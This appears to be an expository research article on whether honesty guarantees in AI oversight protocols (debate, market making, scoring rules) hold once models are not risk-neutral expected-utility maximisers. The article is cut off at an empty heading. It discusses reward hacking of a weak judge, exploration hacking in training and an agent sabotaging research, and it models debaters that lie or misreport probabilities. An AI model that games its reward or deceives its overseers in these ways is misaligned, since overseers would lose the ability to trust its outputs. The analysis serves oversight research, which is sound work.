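# Rationality assumptions behind honesty guarantees in AI oversight: debate, markets, consistency checks and recursive reward

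## What an honesty guarantee promises, and what it takes for granted

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work its supervisors cannot fully check. Developers train such systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the task is a sum or code with a test suite, a program can score the answer. For many other tasks, a person or a weaker AI model has to judge the answer and may judge it wrongly.

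An oversight protocol is a set of rules by which a weaker judge rewards or accepts the answers of a more capable AI. Several research groups propose to help the judge by placing the AI in a game. An honesty guarantee is a theorem or argument that truthful answers are optimal under an oversight protocol, or at least form an equilibrium. These guarantees come from game theory and share its assumption that an agent ranks uncertain rewards consistently and acts on the ranking. Such a theorem can be true whether or not a trained language model behaves this way.

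### Why the judge needs a game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can easily recognise when these are done well. In the hard cases, a person cannot tell whether even a finished answer is right, because the flaw is too subtle.

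*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The result depends on many small decisions, and some requirements are unwritten, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then picking the most surprising one to analyse. Even an expert would find the full output very hard to evaluate directly.

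If the judge rewards whatever looks right, training pushes the AI towards answers that look right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a language model on mathematics problems with a smaller model as the only judge, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The reward went up while the share of correct answers went down. When they added a critic that earned reward by convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments without training. Human and AI judges are more accurate when two advisers argue in front of them than when they have a single adviser, who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Unlike the judge, an opponent has both the ability to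 find a flaw and a reason to point it out.

Debate is the best-known protocol of this sort. Two AI systems argue before a judge, and the winner is the one the judge believes. Market schemes reward whoever moves the judge's opinion. In Evan Hubinger's proposal *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts what the judge will think at the end, and a second model searches for text that would change the judge's opinion as much as possible.

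Other schemes do not involve an argument. In a consistency check, the overseer asks a model several related questions and penalises answers that cannot all be right, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes and a 50% chance that it fails. Peer prediction rewards a model according to how well its answer helps to predict another model's answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a third model, which may be much weaker, to make the predictions. In recursive reward schemes, people train assistants on tasks that people can judge, and then use those assistants to help judge harder tasks.

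### Dominant strategies and two kinds of equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation in which the player may have to act. In AI training, the strategy is the policy, which is the trained model viewed as a rule that maps each input to probabilities over outputs.

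"Honesty is the best strategy" can mean several things. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) includes a small game that shows how they differ. One player picks a row, U or D, and the other picks a column, L or R. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the other players do. U is dominant for the row player because it yields a payoff of 1 instead of 0 against L, and 3 instead of 2 against R. The column player has no dominant strategy, since L is better against U and R is better against D.

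A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Here it is U with L, where both players get 1. If the row player alone switched to D, or the column player alone switched to R, the one who switched would get 0.

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits first and the other plays a best response. If the row player can commit to D, the column player's best response is R, and she collects 2. She gains by giving up her dominant strategy because her commitment changes what he does. A promise she could break would not work, because he would foresee that once he chose R, she would want to switch to U and collect 3.

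If honesty is a dominant strategy, an honest debater needs no theory of its opponent. If honesty is only a Nash equilibrium, it is best as long as the others are honest too, and the same game may have dishonest equilibria. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem on peer prediction is a Nash equilibrium result. It shows that honest reporting is an equilibrium if all the models start from the same probabilities, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher payoff.

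Under a Stackelberg guarantee for debate, for every dishonest strategy that one debater might commit to, some reply beats it, though the reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues call this technically much weaker than dominance and harder to train for, and they offer a protocol with a dominant-strategy guarantee.

The order in which debaters commit to their strategies matters for what anyone has managed to prove about debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) constructs the honest opponent by playing the dishonest debater repeatedly against itself, which works only once the dishonest debater's strategy is fixed. The order may not matter in the game itself, because debate is usually zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and Conitzer points out that in two-player zero-sum games the Nash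 and Stackelberg strategies coincide once players may randomise.

### Four links

Every one of these guarantees gets from the rules of a game to the behaviour of a machine, and the route has four links.

1. Reward: the protocol fixes a reward for each outcome.
2. Motive: the agent cares about that reward and nothing else.
3. Ranking: the agent ranks uncertain rewards in a certain way.
4. Play: the agent plays what it ranks highest.

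Suppose a protocol always gives a truthful answer a reward of 0.6. A false answer gets 1 if it fools the judge, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.6 for truthful answers and 0.5 for false ones, so the designer announces an honesty guarantee, but the AI lies anyway.

An AI may give the same false answer because of any of four failures, and their remedies have little in common. The reward link fails when the judge is easier to fool than the designer believed, so that false answers earn 1 seven times in ten. The motive fails when the AI wants something else, such as steering the user towards a certain product, and will give up some reward for it. The ranking fails when the AI wants only reward but prefers an even chance of 1 to a sure 0.6, as a gambler would. Play fails when the AI would rank truth first if it compared the two, but training settled on false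 answers early and seldom tried anything else.

The axioms of decision theory constrain only how an agent ranks its options. Three matter most for oversight. Under reduction, only the final probabilities count, however many stages produce them. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. Under dominance, an option that is at least as good in every case, and better in some, ranks higher. This is a condition on an agent's preferences, whereas a dominant strategy is a feature of a game. An agent can satisfy all three axioms and still lie because it wants something other than reward. Wanting only reward also doesn't guarantee that an agent satisfies any of them.

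Economists have begun to work without the motive link. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) give the AI a private payoff, unknown to the designer, plus whatever reward the designer attaches to its action. In one example, the designer learns the private payoff from the agents' reports and sets rewards that cancel it, which is possible because rewards to an AI may cost nothing and have no upper limit. The agents still weigh payoffs by probability, so the ranking link remains. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show that a debater can choose, among the arguments that would win, those that also serve some other aim, so even a perfect record of honest wins does not establish the motive link.

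Bergemann and colleagues list three ways to interpret the claim that a language model has a preference ranking. Literally, a model's preferences are whatever training has reinforced. Metaphorically, they are a compact description of stable choices, with no claim about what goes on inside the model. Normatively, they are a standard of coherence that capable systems can be expected to approach under market pressure. The metaphorical reading is enough for most honesty guarantees, and it has the advantage of making the ranking link a testable statement about how a model chooses.

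Most of game theory uses *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, for the ranking link, and does so without comment. *Pure or Unstable* (2026), a paper on Stackelberg games, extends its payoffs to randomised strategies by averaging them, "as usual". This is harmless within game theory, because utilities are defined so that their average reproduces the agent's ranking. Rewards in an oversight protocol are not defined that way. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward, before any penalties, is the share of votes in its favour, so six votes out of eight give 0.75. Calculating the reward this way does not ensure that the model ranks lotteries by their average reward alone. The assumption that it does is called *risk neutrality*.

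How much a guarantee depends on the ranking link varies with the game. Suppose the row player in Conitzer's table commits to a random choice, U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51. The column player still answers with R, and the row player's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.49. Almost any sensible ranking supports both choices, whether or not it uses averages. The row player exchanges a sure 2 for a lottery that pays 2 or 3, and the column player takes a 51% chance of getting 1 over a 49% chance of getting 1. The invented protocol above requires much more, since its guarantee holds only for an agent that prefers a sure 0.6 to an even chance of 1.

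### A guarantee in use

A worked-out example of how a developer might rely on such a guarantee comes from Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting here is an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research inside a sealed datacentre, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example with false results. The company trains the agent through debate and continues to train it while it is in use. The argument then needs four claims:

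1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any approximate global equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate during use below a slightly larger bound, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

An equilibrium is global if neither debater could do better by switching to any other policy, including policies very different from those tried in training. It is approximate if switching could help a debater, but only slightly.

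Claim 2, that the game rewards correctness, applies only to debaters who are already close to equilibrium. Because nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth, Buhl and colleagues compare them with a hypothetical procedure, far too large to run, that would expand every possible argument and counterargument and put every branch before a judge. They assume that this procedure would give correct answers. Training can reach only an approximate equilibrium, so debate reproduces a slightly altered version of the procedure. The developer therefore also has to show that small alterations seldom change the answer, and the sketch provides no evidence for that step.

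The condition has to come from claim 1, which is most vulnerable to exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying strategies that would earn high reward so that training does not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out, and they conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

Of the four links, the sketch explicitly addresses reward, by requiring that human judges be free of large systematic errors, and motive and play, by discussing exploration hacking. It addresses ranking only in a footnote, which defines equilibrium as the point where neither debater "can improve its expected pay-off with a different policy". This definition assumes that debaters rank uncertain rewards by expected value, without stating the axioms that would justify the assumption. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a summary of the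 sketch that lists what debate needs in order to succeed: assurance against exploration hacking, a remedy for false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate, good human input, and continued training in low-stakes settings. The list includes no condition on how the debaters rank uncertain rewards.

The omission could be serious, because the margin for error is thin. Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since proved a theorem for that protocol which puts a number on "approximate". Let *d* be the depth to which the debate breaks a question down, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. Under further conditions on the questions, the debater's answers are wrong in fewer than 5ε of cases, provided that neither player could raise its expected payoff by more than α, where

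α < ε / ρ^(*d*+1).

With ε at 0.01, ρ at 4 and a depth of 3, α must stay below 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, to bound errors at 5% in a game whose payoffs run from −1 to 1. Even a mildly risk-averse debater could give up more average payoff than this by playing the strategy it most prefers, and the theorem would then no longer apply to it.

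## Reduction, independence and dominance: three axioms that are easily confused

A debater can be rational and still fall outside the prover-estimator theorem. An agent whose utility is the square root of its reward prefers a sure reward of 0.3 to an even chance of 1 or nothing, because √0.3 is about 0.55 and the gamble's expected utility is only 0.5. This agent is not risk neutral, but it maximises expected utility and satisfies reduction, independence and dominance.

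Other agents violate one axiom but satisfy the rest, and a guarantee that holds under one kind of violation may fail under another. The axioms are easy to confuse, and economists did so for about thirty years while studying how to pay a person to answer several questions truthfully, a problem close to AI oversight.

### Reduction

Let *p*, *q* and *r* be lotteries over final rewards, and let α be a probability. There are two ways to combine *p* with *r*. The *mixture* α*p* + (1 − α)*r* is a single-stage lottery in which each reward *x* has probability α*p*(*x*) + (1 − α)*r*(*x*). The *compound lottery* ⟨α: *p*; 1 − α: *r*⟩ has two stages. The first selects *p* with probability α and *r* otherwise, and the second draws a reward from the selected lottery.

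Each reward has the same final probability either way. Reduction is the axiom that the agent is therefore indifferent, which economists write with the sign ~:

⟨α: *p*; 1 − α: *r*⟩ ~ α*p* + (1 − α)*r*

The reduction axiom requires a person to value a lottery with several stages the same as a single draw with the same overall chance of each prize. For example, they must treat a bet that pays $10 if two fair coins both land heads as a 25% chance of $10. Someone who would pay $2 for that chance in a single draw, but only $1.50 for the coin bet, violates the axiom. This matters for oversight because many protocols resolve chance in stages, for example by drawing a sub-question at random and then putting it to a judge who may err.

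### Independence with and without stages

Write *p* ≽ *q* when the agent likes *p* at least as much as *q*, and *p* ≻ *q* when it strictly prefers *p*. Independence is the axiom that, for every *r* and every α above zero,

*p* ≽ *q* if and only if α*p* + (1 − α)*r* ≽ α*q* + (1 − α)*r*.

Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies independence, because *r* adds the same amount to both sides and cancels. Many people violate it by preferring a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same choice in both. Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, note that a large literature documents this special preference for certainty, but that recent studies question how prominent it is.

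*Compound independence* looks almost the same, but it concerns tickets:

*p* ≽ *q* if and only if ⟨α: *p*; 1 − α: *r*⟩ ≽ ⟨α: *q*; 1 − α: *r*⟩.

The $3,000 example shows the difference. Suppose the game has two stages. With probability 75% it ends at once with nothing. Otherwise the player receives whichever ticket she chose in advance, a sure $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. A player who prefers the sure $3,000 when the tickets are offered on their own, and also chooses it here, satisfies compound independence. If the same player prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000 when the game has only one stage, she violates independence. She can do both because she also violates reduction, treating one-stage and two-stage lotteries with the same final odds differently.

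*Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal, 1990) shows that compound independence and reduction together imply independence. If *p* ≽ *q*, compound independence implies that replacing *q* with *p* in a compound lottery makes it no worse. Under reduction, each compound lottery is equivalent to the corresponding mixture, so the same ranking holds for the mixtures, as independence requires. Expected utility follows if the agent can also rank all lotteries without cycles and a tiny change in the probabilities never overturns a strict preference.

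Taken alone, reduction and compound independence are each compatible with any ranking of one-stage lotteries, however odd. A person can satisfy reduction by multiplying out the probabilities of every compound lottery and applying her ranking to the result. Or she can satisfy compound independence by replacing each second-stage lottery with its *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount she likes equally well, and then ranking the simple lottery that remains. The two methods give the same ranking of compound lotteries only if she maximises expected utility.

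### Dominance over states, rewards and tickets

Let *f*(ω) and *g*(ω) be what options *f* and *g* pay in state of the world ω. Statewise dominance requires *f* ≻ *g* if *f*(ω) ≽ *g*(ω) in every state and *f*(ω) ≻ *g*(ω) in at least one state that can occur. For example, if one bet pays $25 on a roll of two, another pays $24, and they pay the same on every other roll, anyone who prefers more money should take the first.

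Stochastic dominance depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, not on the states in which they occur. Option *f* stochastically dominates *g* if, for every outcome *x*, *f* has at least as high a probability as *g* of yielding an outcome at least as good as *x*, and a higher probability for some *x*. The axiom then requires the agent to prefer *f*.

Two bets on a die show that stochastic dominance is a stronger requirement than statewise dominance. Bet *f* pays the number rolled, in dollars, plus ten cents. Bet *g* pays a dollar more than the number rolled, except that a six pays only $1. Bet *g* pays more on five of the six faces and less on the sixth, so neither bet dominates the other statewise. But *g* is equally likely to pay each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $6, and *f* is equally likely to pay each of those amounts plus ten cents, so *f* stochastically dominates *g*. An agent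 that picks whichever bet is more likely to pay more takes *g*. It violates stochastic dominance, although it would never choose an option that was worse in some states and better in none.

Much of the confusion in the literature comes from a further ambiguity about what counts as an outcome. Stochastic dominance is a mild condition if the outcomes are final rewards. If they are tickets for further lotteries, it requires that moving probability from a worse ticket to a better one improves the whole lottery, which is essentially compound independence. *Revisiting independence and stochastic dominance for compound lotteries* shows that stochastic dominance and independence are equivalent when reduction holds and both apply to compound lotteries of every depth. An agent that satisfies reduction can therefore violate independence while respecting dominance over final rewards, but not while respecting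 dominance over tickets.

### Rank-dependent utility

The standard model of such an agent is rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982. It weights each outcome by its probability and also by its place in the order from worst to best. Arrange the outcomes in that order as *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the chance of getting *x*ᵢ or something worse, with *P*₀ = 0. The value of the lottery is

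*V* = Σ *u*(*x*ᵢ) × (*w*(*P*ᵢ) − *w*(*P*ᵢ₋₁)),

where *u* is a utility function and *w* is an increasing function with *w*(0) = 0 and *w*(1) = 1. If *w*(*P*) = *P*, this is expected utility. If *w* rises steeply at first, the agent gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Ruth is a hypothetical decision-maker whose utility equals the number of dollars she receives. She gives the worst quarter of a lottery a weight of 0.40, the next quarter 0.10, and the two best quarters 0.25 each, so *w*(0.25) = 0.40, *w*(0.5) = 0.50 and *w*(0.75) = 0.75. Let L be a coin toss that pays $3 or nothing. Ruth values L at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.50, so she prefers it to a sure $1 but would rather have a sure $2.

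Ruth respects stochastic dominance over money because she gives every part of the distribution positive weight, so moving any part to a higher amount raises the total. Economists value the model largely for this property. According to *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2020), Tversky and Kahneman rebuilt their prospect theory this way in 1992 because the original version violated dominance.

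But Ruth violates independence. She prefers L to the sure $1, but her preference reverses when each is mixed half and half with a sure $2. The mixture with L pays nothing a quarter of the time, $2 half the time and $3 a quarter of the time, and she values it at 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.45. The mixture with the sure $1 pays $1 or $2 with equal chances, and she values it at 1.50.

### Paying for one question at random

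An experimenter who wants to know a person's preferences faces a small version of the overseer's problem. He cannot observe the preferences directly, so he has to design payments that make honesty worthwhile. This is easy when he asks only one question, because he can give the subject whatever she chooses, but it becomes hard when he asks several.

The statistician Leonard Savage described the difficulty in 1954 with an example that Healy retells in *ExpEcon Methods*. A hot man likes a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim and is entitled to it, a choice between the shower and the beer becomes a choice between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer.

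Paying for every answer also invites hedging. Suppose a subject earns $1 for matching her opponent's move in a game and another $1 for correctly guessing that move. If she plays and guesses according to her real belief, she gets $2 or nothing. If she plays one move and guesses the other, she gets $1 for sure. A cautious subject will therefore misreport her belief.

Savage's remedy was to have the man rank all three pleasures, then to draw two at random and give him the one he had ranked higher. Savage credited the idea to Allen Wallis and Maurice Allais. Experimenters now call the general method random problem selection. The subject answers every question, a die roll selects one, and she receives what she chose there. Telling the truth statewise dominates lying, because if she lies on question two, she gets something worse when the roll selects that question and the same thing when it selects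 any other.

*Incentives in Experiments* (Healy, Azrieli and Chambers, 2016; journal version 2018) proves a converse. If the experimenter assumes only that subjects respect dominance, random problem selection is essentially the only truthful payment scheme. "Truthful" here means that the subject strictly prefers what she gets for true answers to what she would get for any others. The idea behind the proof is that, if the experimenter can rely only on dominance, the truth must be at least as good for the subject as every lie, whatever the die shows. Each result of the roll must therefore pay her favourite item from some set, and her answers must reveal which item that is.

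A roll may still pay a fixed prize regardless of the answers, or pay according to a question the experimenter never asked, if the other answers settle it. When subjects know the probabilities, as with dice, and respect stochastic dominance, a few more schemes induce truthful answers. For example, if a subject has compared *x* with *y*, *x* with *z* and *y* with *z*, the experimenter can give her the item she ranks first with probability 0.8 and the one she ranks second with probability 0.2. Such schemes depend on overlapping questions, and *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* concludes that they are not widely applicable.

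Azrieli, Chambers and Healy assume that each subject has one fixed ranking and never errs or chooses at random. They add that once behaviour is random, "even the definition of incentive compatibility becomes unclear" (incentive compatibility is the technical name for truthfulness). This limit of the theory matters for AI because a language model's choices usually have a random element.

### How a subject who reduces can be led to lie

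Economists have had an example in which random selection fails since Charles Holt's work in 1986, long before that theorem. The subject answers two questions, one offering L or a sure $1 and the other offering L or a sure $2, and a fair coin decides which answer counts. Ruth's true answers are L to the first and $2 to the second. The table shows how she evaluates giving these answers, and how she evaluates giving a false answer to the first question.

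| Answers | Final chances | Value if Ruth reduces | Value if she replaces tickets by certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and $2 (true) | 25% $0, 50% $2, 25% $3 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| $1 and $2 (false) | 50% $1, 50% $2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

If Ruth multiplies out the probabilities, she lies, because she is then choosing between the two mixtures on which she violated independence. If she instead treats L as a ticket worth $1.50 to her, she answers honestly, because the truth gives her an even chance of $1.50 or $2, which is better than the even chance of $1 or $2 she would get by lying. Her preferences over one-stage lotteries are the same in both cases, so the different answers come from how she handles the stages.

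Another design would not help if she reduces. *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* proves that, for these two questions, no payment scheme is truthful for every subject who follows rank-dependent utility and cares only about final chances. The argument starts from expected-utility maximisers who are indifferent between L and $1. They must also be indifferent between the payments that follow the two answers, so changing the answer from $1 to L can only move probability from $1 to $0 and $3 in equal parts. For the scheme to be truthful for rank-dependent subjects too, this shift must be as large as possible, so a subject who answers L and $2 must receive exactly L. But the same reasoning applied to the second question shows that she must receive exactly $2, and no scheme can meet both requirements.

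The problem also affects prices. A common way to find out what an item is worth to someone is to ask for her valuation *m* and then draw a random offer *d*. If *d* is below *m*, she keeps the item. Otherwise she sells it for *d*. Suppose Ruth owns L, her true valuation is $1.50, and the offer is equally likely to be $1 or $2. If she states $1.50, she keeps L when the offer is $1 and sells it when the offer is $2, which gives the final chances in the first row of the table. If she states $1, she sells either way, which gives the chances in the second row. If Ruth reduces, she therefore understates what L is worth to her.

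Karni and Safra (1987), in *"Preference Reversal" and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, proved that experiments of this type can elicit certainty equivalents if and only if preferences are linear in the probabilities, as they are under expected utility. Many economists concluded that random selection, too, is truthful only for people who maximise expected utility. Healy points out that Karni and Safra had implicitly assumed reduction. Without reduction, the method requires compound independence, which a person can satisfy while violating independence. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice* analyses the price method in the same way, treating a stated valuation as a list of answers to questions of the form "the item or *d* dollars?", one of which counts. Respect for dominance is then enough to make the valuation truthful, unless the subject also applies reduction.

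Karni and Safra hoped to explain preference reversal, in which people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Their explanation has not held up well, though this does not affect the theorem itself. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) found that violations of independence, reduction or transitivity could not adequately account for the pattern, and that its main cause was people's tendency to overprice bets with a small chance of a large payoff.

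### Whether people take one question at a time

Holt's failure requires someone who reduces compound lotteries but violates independence, and such people may be rare. Healy cites an experiment by Yoram Halevy (2007), who asked people to price a $2 bet on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns. The first urn held five red and five black balls, and the second held an unknown mixture. The other two were compound lotteries, in which chance determined the urn's contents before a ball was drawn. Someone who reduces would see the same even odds in these two as in the first urn. Only 17% of subjects priced the bets as reduction requires. Almost all of that group, 16% of the whole sample, also priced the unknown urn the same as the first.

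Healy takes this as evidence that people who reduce also maximise expected utility, and so have no reason to lie under random selection. This does not strictly follow, because indifference to unknown odds is a different property from independence. Halevy also obtained his prices with the random-offer method and paid for all four, though he argued that the method elicits true prices under the theories he was comparing.

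There is other evidence that reduction often fails. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) tested it with known odds, using one-stage lotteries, two-stage lotteries and the one-stage equivalents of those two-stage lotteries. The test had to allow for the fact that paying for one randomly chosen question is itself a compound lottery, which can affect the results. The published version reports violations of reduction and finds that a form of rank-dependent utility describes behaviour better than expected utility does.

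Other experiments test more directly whether the other questions change a subject's answer. In *Incentive Compatible Experiments*, Healy summarises an experiment run with Alexander Brown, in which subjects made a long series of choices between a safer and a riskier option. When all the choices appeared in one list, 52% took the risky option on row 14 if any row might count, compared with 70% if they knew that only row 14 would. When each choice appeared on its own screen, in random order, the figures were 59% and 56%. Seeing the questions side by side seems to have made people treat them as one large problem.

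Another test checks whether subjects hedge between two bets on an urn with unknown contents, one that pays if the ball drawn is red and one that pays if it is blue. A subject who takes both, with one to be paid at random, has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. By Healy's estimate, about 2% of subjects in his experiment with Samantha Stelnicki made choices and reported odds that fit this reasoning. *Randomize at your own Risk* found it to be much more common, with about half of the subjects who disliked unknown odds treating their choices as a single problem and the other half treating each choice separately.

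On balance, random selection works fairly well on people when the experimenter shows them one question at a time, partly because most of them don't multiply probabilities across stages. This is little reassurance for AI oversight, because a model that is good at arithmetic may reduce compound lotteries much more reliably than a person does. If its ranking of one-stage lotteries also violates independence, it is in the same position as the Ruth who lies.

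### With two prizes, independence is unnecessary

Holt's example has four possible final payments, from $0 to $3. The difficulty disappears if there are only two final outcomes, winning and losing. An agent that prefers winning, reduces compound lotteries and respects stochastic dominance over final outcomes will always choose the option with the higher chance of winning.

The proof follows directly from the definitions. Let A and B be lotteries with any number of stages, whose only final outcomes are winning and losing. Let *a* and *b* be the overall chances of winning under A and B respectively, with *a* > *b*.

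1. By reduction, the agent is indifferent between A and a one-stage lottery that wins with probability *a*. It is likewise indifferent between B and a one-stage lottery that wins with probability *b*.
2. Both one-stage lotteries are certain to yield something at least as good as losing, and the first has the higher chance of winning. It therefore stochastically dominates the second, and the agent prefers it.
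3. Since the agent's ranking is transitive, it prefers A to B.

If *a* = *b*, both lotteries reduce to the same one and the agent is indifferent. The chance of winning alone determines the ranking.

The proof doesn't assume independence, but independence holds anyway for lotteries with two prizes. If A gives a higher chance of winning than B, A's mixture still has the higher chance after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery. Ruth, for example, values a probability *a* of winning at 1 − *w*(1 − *a*) if winning is worth 1 to her and losing 0. This value rises whenever *a* rises, so her distorted weights change the values she gives to lotteries but not their order. Risk aversion doesn't change the order either, because with two prizes there is no middling reward for a cautious agent to settle for.

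Reduction, however, is essential. Suppose Ruth replaces tickets by their certainty equivalents. A single draw with a 75% chance of winning is worth 0.60 to her, the combined weight of the three best quarters. She can instead take a coin toss that wins outright on heads and gives her a ticket with a 25% chance of winning on tails. She values the ticket at 0.25 and the whole toss at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so she prefers it to the single draw even though her true chance of winning is only 62.5%. Replacing tickets by certainty equivalents keeps her honest under random problem selection, but in a contest with two prizes it leads her to prefer a lower chance of winning.

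The result also assumes that the agent assigns a definite probability to winning. A debater has to estimate how a judge will vote, and if it treats unknown odds differently from known ones, as most of Halevy's subjects did, the proof does not apply. Even when the proof applies, the agent maximises its chance of winning according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong.

The result fails if there is a third final outcome. If a debate can end in a draw, dominance does not determine whether a sure draw is better than an even chance of winning or losing, so the agent's attitude to risk matters again. Partial credit, such as the vote shares that Kenton and colleagues used as rewards, has the same effect. A designer could restore two outcomes by using the vote share as the probability of receiving a single fixed reward, much as some experimenters pay for forecasts in lottery tickets instead of money.

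## Paying for a stated probability: scoring rules and risk neutrality

In some oversight protocols, such as market making and consistency checks, the model states a probability instead of giving an argument. The overseer then needs a reward that makes reporting its true belief the model's best option. The usual scoring rules do this only if the model is risk-neutral.

Suppose an agent believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *r*. After everyone learns whether the event happened (*x* = 1) or not (*x* = 0), the agent receives a payment *s*(*r*, *x*). The function *s* is called a scoring rule. It is *proper* if, whatever the agent believes, reporting *r* = *q* gives the highest expected payment. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower expected payment.

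A scoring rule can look fair without being proper. Suppose an agent gets 100 points, minus one for every percentage point between its report and the outcome, which counts as 100% if the event happens and 0% if it doesn't. An agent that believes the event is 75% likely gets either 75 or 25 points for reporting 75%, an average of 62.5. If it reports 100% instead, it gets either 100 points or 0, an average of 75.

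The quadratic rule, which dates from 1950, squares the error instead:

*s*(*r*, *x*) = 100[1 − (*r* − *x*)²]

The expected payment is then

100[1 − *q*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *q*)*r*²] = 100[1 − *q*(1 − *q*)] − 100(*r* − *q*)².

The report *r* appears only in the last term, a penalty that disappears when *r* = *q*. An agent that cares only about its average payment therefore does best only by reporting *q*. But the penalty is small when *r* is close to *q*. A report that is off by ten percentage points costs the agent one point in a hundred.

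### Savage's convex functions

In 1971 Leonard Savage characterised all proper scoring rules. For a fixed report *r*, the expected payment is a straight line in the belief *q*, running from *s*(*r*, 0) at *q* = 0 to *s*(*r*, 1) at *q* = 1. *H*(*q*) is the expected payment of an agent who believes *q* and reports *q*. If the rule is proper, the line for *r* touches *H* at *q* = *r* and never rises above it. *H* is therefore the maximum of these straight lines, which makes it convex.

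The construction also works in reverse. Take any convex function *H*, and at each point *r* draw a line with slope *h*(*r*) that touches it from below. The heights of the line at its two ends are the payments:

*s*(*r*, *x*) = *H*(*r*) + *h*(*r*)(*x* − *r*)

The quadratic rule uses *H*(*q*) = 100(1 − *q* + *q*²), which falls from 100 at either end to 75 in the middle. The tangent line at *q* = 0.75 has a value of 43.75 at *q* = 0 and 93.75 at *q* = 1. Every strictly convex function gives a strictly proper rule, so a designer can choose from infinitely many. All of them rely on risk neutrality, because the argument uses the average payment as the value of each report.

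### Four agents with the same belief

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) illustrates the problem with an investor who asks an analyst how likely a project is to succeed and pays by the quadratic rule. The analyst believes 0.75. If he reports 0.75, he gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. If he reports 0.5, he gets 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75.

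Much milder departures from risk neutrality also distort the report. The table covers four agents who all assign a probability of 0.75. For each possible report, it gives the sure payment that each agent would value as much as making that report. The third agent's utility is the square of the payment, so it likes risk. The fourth is Ruth, whose utility equals the payment but who gives the worst quarter of a lottery a weight of 0.40.

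| Report | Pays on success / failure | Risk neutral | Square-root utility | Squared utility | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75 / 75 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 0.60 | 84 / 64 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 79.5 | 76.0 |
| 0.69 | 90.4 / 52.4 | 80.9 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.2 |
| 0.75 | 93.75 / 43.75 | 81.25 | 79.5 | 84.1 | 73.75 |
| 1.00 | 100 / 0 | 75.0 | 56.25 | 86.6 | 60.0 |

The agent with square-root utility prefers reporting the truth to reporting 0.5, but its best report is roughly 0.69. The risk-seeking agent claims certainty. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* credits Winkler and Murphy with showing in 1970 that, for some utility functions, risk aversion pulls reports towards even odds and risk seeking makes them very sharp. Ruth reports 0.60, the total weight she gives to the three better quarters. She would prefer a guaranteed 75 to the payments for telling the truth.

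An overseer who sees only the reports cannot correct for risk aversion, because a report of 0.69 could come from a risk-neutral agent who believes 0.69 or from a risk-averse one who believes 0.75.

### Rules that work at every level of risk aversion

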